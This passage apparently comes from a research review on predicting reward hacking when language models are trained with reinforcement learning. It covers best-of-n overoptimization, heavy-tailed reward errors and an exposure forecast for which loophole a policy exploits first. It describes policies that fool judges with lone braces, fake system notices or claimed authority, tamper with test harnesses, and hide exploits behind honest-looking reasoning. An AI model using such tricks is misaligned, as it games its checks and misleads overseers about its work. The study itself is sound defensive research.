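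The averages also combine very different prompts. For prompts that didn't specify a position, a person found a correct image among the original model's first three about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. For prompts such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Within 128 attempts, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not, but the original model solved 10 of them when given 1,024 attempts.

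Training multiplied the odds of a correct image by about six on average, but the factor varied widely across prompts and was larger where the original model was weaker. If the factor had been the same on every prompt, a single n might have summarized the effect of training. A uniform factor of six would have given the trained model 61.5% accuracy, compared with the actual 68.0%.

The uneven effect probably also occurs with text, because Cheng and colleagues found that training raised coverage on some tasks and lowered it on others. A developer should therefore not expect one value of n to represent a whole run, especially for rare behavior. The image study also illustrates Gao and colleagues' warning that a gold score may share the judge's errors. The judge most similar to the vision-language picker accepted 35% of the wrong images the picker selected, but only 19% of the trained model's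 wrong images.

The study's numbers don't apply directly to forecasts of reward model exploitation. It measured correct images rather than exploitation, and it used finished public models, so it can't show how the equivalent n grows as training continues. Training's advantage also came mostly from the first steps of image generation, a process with no exact counterpart in text generation. On 33 prompts where training helped a lot, 89% of the gain remained when the trained model did only the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model did the rest.

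### Gold curves that change direction

Even when the target is best-of-n itself, a small probe can be misleading about larger n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examined gold curves for many small proxies, using a public set of 12,600 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The gold scores came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% of the labels flipped.

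Many gold curves rose and then fell, and this pattern was clearer when the proxy was trained on fewer comparisons or on data with flipped labels. In other runs, the gold score declined from the first samples. In two settings with flipped labels, the gold score stayed flat or fell at low and middle values of n, then rose suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues call this late recovery "reward grokking" and leave explaining its cause to later work.

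These shapes follow from how the gold score changes along the judge's ranking. On average, the response that best-of-n keeps is at the 94th percentile of that ranking at n = 16 and at the 99.9th at n = 1,000. At n = 16, the kept response comes from the judge's top thousandth only 1.6% of the time, so the small probe provides almost no information about the responses that determine the result at large n.

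A developer who stops the probe at n = 16 would misread two of the three shapes. If the gold score peaks later, the developer sees only the rise and thinks the judge is safe to optimize against. If the gold score recovers later, the developer sees a flat or falling curve and may reject a judge whose highest-ranked responses are good. A steady decline from the first samples is the easiest shape to read, but a developer with only a small probe can't distinguish it from a decline that later reverses.

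Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the expected gold score under best-of-n has at most one turning point. If this were true, a developer who had seen a peak could rule out a later recovery. But the theorem fails for some judges, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the gold score is 1 for responses between the judge's 90th and 99th percentiles and for the top ten-thousandth, and 0 for all others. The expected gold score is then

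$$0.99^n - 0.9^n + 1 - 0.9999^n.$$

| n | Expected gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |

The gold score peaks near n = 25, falls almost to zero by n = 500, and recovers by n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues found a similar fall and recovery on a single prompt, a riddle about something full of holes.

Other judges fail early enough for a modest probe to detect the problem. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to choose among up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They used correct answers as the gold score:

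| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

All three tests used the same judge and policy, but accuracy fell by 3 points on one and by almost 16 on another. A probe on school mathematics would have underestimated the damage on mixed reasoning tasks, so a probe's prompts need to match those in the target run.

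### Very large errors that are also very rare

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward model's scores as well as their order, so one very large error can matter more than many small ones.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how well a KL penalty protects against such errors. They write the judge's score as true quality plus an error, and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed distributions. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of a value above $x$ eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-tx}$. In a heavy-tailed one, it falls more slowly than every such exponential, so extreme values are much more common.

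The paper's first result is that if the judge's scores on the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change over such a small distance, so these policies are practically no better than the starting policy. This result doesn't require the judge's errors to be independent of quality.

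A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by giving slightly more probability to responses with huge errors. Suppose the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so errors above 1,000 originally appear in one response in a billion. If the policy makes them appear in 1% of its responses, the average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead makes errors above a million appear in one response out of 100,000, the average score also rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

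With a light tail, shifting probability to more extreme errors does not reduce the KL divergence needed to raise the average score. If the probability of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$, both changes add about 10 to the average score and require about 10 nats.

The result shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL distance would more likely both grow. They also note that a bounded score prevents this failure, so it can't occur with a judge that only accepts or rejects. Such a judge can still be exploited, but no single response can receive an enormous reward.

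The favorable result for light tails requires more conditions. The best policy's average true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, true quality has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution.

Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, but the judge makes errors only on responses of middling quality. These errors are normal with a standard deviation of two, so both tails are light, and they average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the score threshold rises, the average quality of responses above it approaches zero, the starting average, because the highest scores increasingly come from middling responses with large errors. Real judges probably violate independence too, since Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization,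 which shouldn't occur with independent, light-tailed errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens gave ambiguous evidence of heavy tails. They also searched directly for strings with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the starting policy and gain only about 0.02 in average score. This string was therefore not a practical threat, but the search covered only a tiny part of all possible strings.

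A small sample gives little information about the tail because it contains few extreme responses. On average, only 16 of 16,000 responses come from the top thousandth, and fewer than two from the top ten-thousandth. Suppose a judge gives normally distributed scores to nearly all responses but scores one in 100,000 at 1,000. A sample of 16,000 has an 85% chance of missing those responses, in which case its scores would look normally distributed. If training made them 1% of responses, the average score would rise by 10 while KL divergence increased by only 0.06 nats, so a typical KL penalty would barely discourage the change.

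Fitting a normal curve to the highest observed scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the curve only extends the pattern in those scores. A developer can learn more by searching for high-scoring responses than by drawing a few thousand more samples. The largest scores in a batch are also worth checking individually, since a single score of 1,000 would be a clear warning.

### Sudden transitions and smooth training curves

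An older worry is that exploitation might begin too abruptly for any small experiment to predict. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments, including traffic control and an Atari game, with proxy rewards that differed from the intended goal. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once the agent's capability passed a threshold.

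In one traffic task, the intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge cars onto a highway, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the ramp so those on the highway could keep driving fast.

These agents were small networks in simulators, not language models. The traffic result compares separately trained networks of different sizes, so it is mainly a reason for caution about using a small policy as a stand-in for a much larger one. A change within a single run can look just as sudden without any threshold. In the earlier example, the exploit's odds grew at a constant rate, taking ten doublings to reach 1% of responses and only seven more to pass half. A chart of its share would look flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

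More recent work shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can be quite predictable. Khatri and colleagues fitted the share of correct answers, $R$, to the compute spent on training, $C$, with the formula

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the share at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the gain has been reached, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. They measured $R$ every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

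For an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched later measurements up to 100,000. For a larger Llama 4 model, the curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely matched later measurements up to 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02.

The forecasts worked for stable recipes, and most used about half of the final compute. The fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the results less stable, so a short probe might end before the predictable part of the curve begins. Recipes that looked better early could also finish worse. Smaller batches, for instance, led at first but reached a lower ceiling.

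Cheng and colleagues tested similar forecasts on problems unlike those in training. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. They also compared the formula above with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code leveled off.

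All of this evidence concerns intended reward. Khatri and colleagues trained on problems with answers that a program could check, so the proxy score and the gold score were nearly the same. Their formula can level off at a ceiling but can't turn downward, so it can't predict a falling gold score. With a fallible judge, the proxy score might follow the formula closely even as the policy switched from doing the task to exploiting the judge, and the good fit would be falsely reassuring.

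Their own experiments showed a milder effect. With small batches, accuracy on the held-out problems kept improving while performance on separate benchmarks stagnated early. A forecast based only on the held-out problems would have correctly predicted the improvement but missed the stagnation.

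## Predicting the first exploited loophole from samples of the starting policy

A best-of-n probe and a short training run both optimize against the judge and then examine the result. The exposure forecast of Lyu and colleagues, tested on 14 kinds of worthless response, needs no optimization. It addresses a puzzling result with judges for mathematics.

### A flawed judge that the policy did not exploit

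Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on mathematics problems. A rule-based program checked each answer, and a small language model re-examined the answers the program rejected. One run used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a public reasoning model, as this second judge, and another used a version of it that the researchers had fine-tuned for grading. On a fixed test set, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

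The fine-tuned judge nevertheless led to a worse policy. After about 450 steps the proxy score rose sharply, but the gold score from GPT-4o did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. With the original model as judge, the two scores stayed close.

Huang and colleagues then audited both judges with 13 kinds of worthless answer on 471 problems. The original judge did badly too:

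| Kind of worthless answer | Accepted by original judge | Accepted by fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority ("my advanced algorithms" say so) | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Claimed proof, with no proof given | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |

Based on these rates, a developer would expect problems with both judges, and more gibberish with the original one. Huang and colleagues guess that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws.

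Part of the answer may simply be that averages over many empty symbols hid a difference between the judges. When Lyu and colleagues audited both judges again, one string at a time, the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. Training reinforces the particular string that the policy writes, and across their audits the acceptance rate for a single string differed from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

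### Propensity times false-positive rate

A training step can reinforce an exploit only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Exposure therefore multiplies the rate at which the starting policy writes a pattern (its propensity, $p$) by the rate at which the judge accepts it (its false-positive rate, $F$). With $N$ responses per training step, the policy collects on average

$$N\,p\,F$$

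rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues predicted that the pattern with the highest exposure would take hold first.

An invented example with 256 responses per step shows how this can differ from both of the simpler forecasts:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Rewarded exploits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone opening brace | 0.4% | 90% | 0.36% | 0.92 |
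| Fake system notice | 4.0% | 10% | 0.40% | 1.02 |
| Claimed proof | 1.5% | 60% | 0.90% | 2.30 |

Auditing the judge alone predicts that the policy will exploit the brace first, while counting what the policy writes predicts the fake notice. Exposure combines both factors and predicts the claimed proof, which ranks second on each but earns more than twice as many rewards as either of the others.

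The formula also implies that exploitation should start earlier with larger batches, since $N$ multiplies the whole expression. Deng and colleagues saw this in their coding runs, where sampling more responses per prompt could lead to earlier exploitation.

### Seeding the patterns on purpose

The policy in the experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, working on problems with whole-number answers. On its own, it hardly ever wrote worthless responses of the listed kinds. Lyu and colleagues found 19 in 174,760 samples. A judge that accepted all of them would have given only about 0.03 rewards per step, or one every 36 steps.

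So they raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with worthless strings, and trained the policy briefly on the mixture. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They split the 14 patterns at random into three groups and rotated the doses over three starting policies, an arrangement called a Latin square:

| Starting policy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
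|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The rotation separates a pattern's false-positive rate with the judge from the starting policy's propensity to produce it. With a given judge, each pattern's false-positive rate stays fixed while its propensity changes from one starting policy to the next. Without such a design, a judge may well accept the same formats that the policy favors, and nobody could tell which factor determined the first exploited loophole.

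Lyu and colleagues measured each propensity from 4,000 samples, about 5% as many as one training run generates, and recorded the exposures before training. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They used the judge's verdict as the only reward and applied no KL penalty.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four core judges with three starting policies on both hard and easy problems. Another nine used three held-out judges on hard problems to test whether the method transfers. The last three used a policy without seeding. Hard problems were those the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times.

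### What exposure predicted

Twelve of the 36 runs had an onset, by the study's threshold of a sustained five-point rise. Neither factor alone named the first exploited pattern as often as exposure did:

| Score | First exploited pattern named | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the 24 core runs, a forecast that treated the least accurate judges as the riskiest had an AUROC of 0.379, worse than guessing.

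The gap between 0.974 and 0.937 looks small because many of the comparisons are easy. Both scores treat a pattern as safe if the judge never accepts it. One of the core judges, xVerify-0.5B-I, accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, and the policy exploited it in none of its six runs. Picking the winner from several viable candidates is harder, and the false-positive rate did no better at this than a coin flip. In five of the 12 runs, the winner ranked first on neither factor, like the claimed proof in the example.

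All 12 runs started from the same three seeded policies, however, so they are less independent than the count suggests.

In the main runs, every pattern that took hold began with at least 1.92 rewarded exploits per step. Used as a fixed threshold, that level correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-back judges. It is also consistent with the puzzling difference between the two related judges. With the original DeepSeek model as judge, the highest exposure passed 1.92 for only one of the three starting policies, and only that policy exploited the judge. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge.

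Onset also came sooner at higher exposure. With $x$ as the number of rewarded exploits per step at the start, the fitted onset step was

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

This is close to one over exposure, as expected if exploitation takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewards, since a pattern that collects them twice as fast should need half as long. However, the number of rewards before onset varied widely, from 234 to 804. The claimed proof in the example, with 2.30 rewards per step, would take hold at about step 119, with a 90% window from step 64 to step 223. A developer could plan checks around this forecast but could not safely train up to the predicted step.

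The timing could also reflect exponential growth from each pattern's initial share, in which case onset would depend on the logarithm of the pattern's propensity. A score based on this correlated with the onset steps at 0.73, compared with −0.84 for exposure (the signs differ because the first score predicts delay and the second predicts speed). With 14 onsets in total, including two later ones, the difference is only mild evidence for exposure.

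Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for four runs, then repeated those runs with one pattern blocked by rule. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four, and each of those patterns was exploited within its predicted window. Predictions based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four. Blocking the pattern that was exploited first in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps.

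In the fourth run, exposure predicted that the policy would exploit the fake system notice, but it exploited claimed authority instead. The judge accepted 30% of responses with the notice, only slightly more than the 26% of ordinary responses it accepted. GRPO does very little to reinforce a pattern with such a small edge.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Every onset came on hard problems. The core runs include 12 pairs that differ only in difficulty, and in seven of them the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns that started with as many as 9.4 rewarded exploits per step never reached onset.

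GRPO compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. The average reward is $q$, so an accepted response lies $1-q$ above it and a rejected one lies $q$ below. Adding up the squared distances gives

$$8q(1-q)^2 + 8(1-q)q^2 = 8q(1-q).$$

The sample variance divides this sum by seven. An accepted response therefore has the advantage

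$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

*SPPO* (2026), a paper on a related training method, derives the version for large groups, in which the factor of 7/8 disappears.

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard prompts and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The formula gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of the worthless responses to both kinds of prompt, but each acceptance on a hard prompt pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy prompt.

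Rejected exploits count too, because they push the policy the other way. A pattern with false-positive rate $F$ earns the positive advantage with probability $F$ and the negative one otherwise. Leaving out the factor for group size, its expected advantage is

$$\frac{F(1-q) - (1-F)q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{F-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

So training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average response. For example, a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an expected advantage of 1.0 on hard prompts with $q$ = 0.20. On easy prompts with $q$ = 0.65, its expected advantage is about −0.1, and training slowly removes it. Prompt difficulty can therefore change whether training reinforces or removes a pattern, as well as how strongly it does so.

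Lyu and colleagues multiply this quantity by propensity to get what they call the expected-advantage score. They use the acceptance rate on the starting policy's own outputs for $q$, so the score requires no training either. It correctly predicted all 12 winners of the main runs and raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by giving lower scores to the high-exposure patterns on easy problems. It still missed the winner of the fourth blocked run, which it ranked second. Lyu and colleagues report the score as a secondary analysis.

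Switching to Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, would weaken the effect of difficulty without removing it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this division gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest prompts. Without it, the advantage of an accepted exploit is $1-q$, which would still be 0.77 to 0.81 on the hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on the easy ones, a ratio of a little over two.

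One weakness of the comparison is that the two pools mix their sources in different proportions. The gap in acceptance rates is about as large within a single source, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on single-source pools.

Difficulty also matters in coding tasks. CATCH (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a testbed for reinforcement learning on coding tasks with built-in loopholes. According to Lyu and colleagues, CATCH showed that both a model's initial propensity to exploit and the difficulty of earning reward affect when exploitation emerges. Deng and colleagues also found that initial propensity alone doesn't determine when exploitation begins.

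Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty verifiers and describe a more misleading sequence. In one study, the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. Early attempts failed and the policy went back to solving problems honestly, so anyone who checked then would have concluded that the danger was over. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward, and one model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its responses.

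Harder tasks may raise propensity as well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, without training them, on three puzzle games with built-in loopholes at five levels of difficulty. In most combinations of model and game, cheating became more frequent as difficulty increased. Samples from easier prompts could therefore understate propensity, so a developer should measure it on prompts as hard as those in the target run.

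### Why the forecast stops at the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, which exploitation then changes. In six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

The formula for expected advantage explains how this happens. In two of the runs, the judge (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) accepted a lone opening brace on 69% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 86%. The policy initially wrote the brace about four times as often as "Thought process:", and the brace took hold at step 40 in both runs. Both patterns could grow at first because their acceptance rates were far above the initial average of about 22%.

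As braces fill the policy's output, though, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%. A brace is then an average response with no advantage, while "Thought process:" still has an expected advantage of (0.86 − 0.69)/0.46, or about 0.37. "Thought process:" reached onset at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and by step 300 it had replaced the brace in both. Before training, its exposure was 1.2 to 1.5 rewarded exploits per step, lower than that of any pattern that took hold in the main runs.

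*Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly describes GRPO with an error-free verifier as a selection process that moves probability from below-average to above-average types of response. The average rises as the above-average types become more common.

The audit supplies a list of candidates for a takeover, which are all the patterns that the judge accepts more often than the predicted winner. It doesn't show which of them will stay in the policy's responses. In another pair of runs, with the same judge and the same seeding doses, claimed authority took hold first, although claimed proof had the higher false-positive rate. In one run, claimed proof replaced it 20 steps later. In the other, claimed proof had already dropped out of the policy's responses, and nothing replaced claimed authority before the run ended.

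Other forecasts made before training also seem to lose accuracy as training proceeds. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a study that predicted how policies would respond to edits of a reward model. The predicted ranking of the edits held for the first 30 steps but had reversed by step 200. The predicted order did last for real upgrades of the reward model.

### Whether the result depends on seeding

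One objection is that the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the exploits and then predicted that it would use them. In the main runs, worthless strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and few developers would train on data like that.

Lyu and colleagues answered with six further runs that seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that exposure contradicted one of its two factors, and recorded the predictions in advance. Each row below covers two runs and gives propensity first, then the false-positive rate:

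| Exploited first | Other seeded pattern | Factor that named the wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority (2.1–2.2%, 61%) | Claimed proof (0.4–0.6%, 90%) | False-positive rate |
| Opening brace (2.5–2.6%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.6–0.7%, 86%) | False-positive rate |
| Claimed proof (1.4–1.6%, 90%) | Fake system notice (1.9–2.0%, 30%) | Propensity |

The exposure predictions were correct in all six cases. The onsets came at steps 40 to 60, inside the predicted windows but earlier than the predicted steps of 59 to 84, so the timing fit from the heavily seeded runs predicted onsets too late here.

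Contamination on this scale is realistic. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of six models trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

However, these runs could not test cases where two patterns had similar exposure. Lyu and colleagues trained a starting policy only if its top pattern was expected to produce at least 2.5 rewarded exploits per step and clearly more than the next pattern. In the six runs, the winner's exposure was 2.3 to 3.8 times that of the other seeded pattern. The team dropped another planned pairing because the disagreement between exposure and propensity was too unstable to test.

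The evidence that raising propensity causes exploitation is also weaker than the evidence for the ranking. In the core runs, none of the patterns seeded at 0.3% took hold, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend is in the expected direction but not quite significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.056), partly because all nine onsets involved just four patterns.

All six runs used the same small policy and the same list of patterns. Without seeding, that policy was far from exploiting anything. The timing formula, extrapolated far beyond its data, predicts that exploitation at the natural rate would begin after more than 11,000 steps, even with a judge that accepts every worthless response.

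### Exploits that nobody planted

Policies do find loopholes without such help. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. Runs that differ only in their random seed have the same starting exposure, so no audit of the starting policy could have predicted which five would collapse.

A fixed list of patterns can miss exploits, as one accidental case shows. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) trained four models with four mixtures of rewards and found exploitation in one of the 16 runs, starting around step 400. The judge, GPT-4o, marked 31.3% of that policy's answers to a set of factual questions as correct, but only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to write headings, bullet points and invented "Key context" sections. Nobody had put such formatting on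 a list of exploits, and a 300-step experiment would have ended before the formatting spread.

The flaw extended beyond that run. When Su had GPT-4o add the same kind of formatting, without changing the content, to answers from policies that had not exploited the judge, the share marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points.

Lists also go out of date. Lyu and colleagues audited Qwen3.8-27B, a judge released in 2026, and it accepted none of their 14 strings on more than 1.5% of problems. They didn't train against it because exposure would have been far too low. If the judge still has flaws that matter, they lie outside the list.

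The closest test with natural errors comes from coding. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with about three tests each, and used roughly 100 additional tests per task to catch wrong programs that the original tests accepted. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting policy and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count is close to a direct measure of each task's exposure, and it predicted well where false positives would earn reward during training (rank correlation 0.80).

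But these rewards did not lead to more exploitation. The share of false positives stayed flat for 400 steps, and the policy ended only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the additional tests. A likely reason is that a wrong program exploits a gap in one task's tests and doesn't work on the next task, whereas an opening brace works on every problem. High exposure is apparently much less dangerous when it comes from hundreds of unrelated errors than when it comes from one reusable trick.

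Exposure also doesn't indicate how much damage an exploit will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) made an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker accept any response that contained a chosen word. Accuracy was 85.6% with an error-free checker. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it and kept solving problems, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code with invented outputs, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

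Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the gold scores that responses containing a trigger received before training. Frequent triggers led to collapse when they appeared in bad answers and to a plateau when they appeared in good ones. A rare trigger could still spread if it appeared in good answers, because it became more common as the model learned to answer well. Lyu and colleagues' patterns contain no real work, so their experiments can't show how well exposure ranks habits that accompany honest answers, such as Su's headings.

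Auditing the judge may be enough to answer some questions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against versions of an exact verifier, each with one stage deliberately degraded. Measurements of the verifier's errors before training predicted which of four outcomes a run would have. Each verifier had a single known defect, so these predictions didn't require working out which of many loopholes the policy would find.

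Very rare exploits are hard to predict from samples, because a pattern that never appears in them has no measurable propensity. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such rates indirectly. The researchers started the model off with a few words of reasoning that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words by itself. At the first checkpoint, this method put the exploit rate at about 3 in a billion, but direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. The method missed the reasoning that usually produced early exploits, which was mostly ordinary and never mentioned cheating.

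## Reading early checkpoints before exploitation is visible

Once training has begun, a developer can also examine early checkpoints, which may show that a policy has learned how to exploit its judge while it still rarely does so. The forecasts of Deng and colleagues draw on completed reference runs and samples from the starting policy, but by definition exclude checkpoints of the target run. Two projects from 2026 rely on evidence from checkpoints. One asked checkpoints of a coding policy about exploits, and the other tried to estimate how likely a checkpoint was to write an exploit.

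### Three measures of what a policy knows about its tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, with GRPO on competition programming problems. An incomplete set of tests replaced the judge, and the reward was the share of them that a program passed. The complete set provided the gold score.

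The incomplete tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, exit before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed the results to "passed". The policy's prompt contained only the problem statement, with no hint of these loopholes. A response counted as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

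Beigi and colleagues call the ability they looked for PRIME, after their title, and divide it into three parts:

- Correctness self-assessment: the policy clearly assesses whether a program solves the task.
- Proxy recognition: it predicts what an incomplete set of tests will accept.
- Exploit reasoning: it names a specific way to pass the tests without solving the task.

They measured each part in three ways. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the reasoning that the policy wrote during training and scored each part from 0 to 5. The same models also scored the policy's answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs, some of which were exploits. Every checkpoint got the same programs, so a change in the answers had to come from the policy. With scores reduced to high or low, the two models agreed on 94% of them, and human annotators agreed with the models on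 92%.

The remaining measure was a set of activation probes. Beigi and colleagues recorded the policy's internal activations just before it answered each question. For each part, they subtracted the average activation on questions with low-scoring answers from the average on questions with high-scoring answers. The difference is a direction, and a checkpoint scores high if its activations lie far along it.

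About a third of the exploit reasoning that the direct questions brought out was missing from what the policy wrote while solving problems. Models also differ in how much they write about their exploits. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader rewards. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two training runs in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120b usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before an exploit, while Kimi K2.5 never announced one.

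Training settings may matter too. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used the same three loopholes and found that policies trained with a KL penalty often exploited the tests while their reasoning described an honest solution. They ran too few comparisons to be sure the penalty caused this.

### The order in which the signals appeared

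In the 14-billion-parameter run, the score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. The gold score peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, by which time about 65% of responses were exploits. Beigi and colleagues set the onset of exploitation at the first of two consecutive evaluations with an exploit rate of at least 25%, which came at about step 164. All three parts of PRIME appeared earlier:

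| Part | Activation probes | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 96 | Step 103 |

No developer could have used the activation probes at step 22, even though they seem to give the earliest warning, because Beigi and colleagues computed the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had become common. A developer might be able to compute them from the starting policy instead. In the coding runs in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), directions for three related concepts hardly changed during reinforcement learning (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). This would still require enough high-scoring answers about exploits, which were most plentiful at step 200.

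The name of the first part, correctness self-assessment, is also misleading, because its scoring rules reward a clear and well-justified answer whether or not it is right. At step 40, after this part had passed its threshold, the policy's reasoning treated 82% of the fixed exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the output was wrong. The early rise therefore shows that the policy gives firmer verdicts, and isn't evidence that it can tell a solution from an exploit.

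The order also concerns sustained exploitation, not the first exploit. In one example from step 40, the policy returned the object that equals everything, and its reasoning was that this ensured equality with the target. A similar response at step 140 included a remark that it did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

### What an early score forecasts

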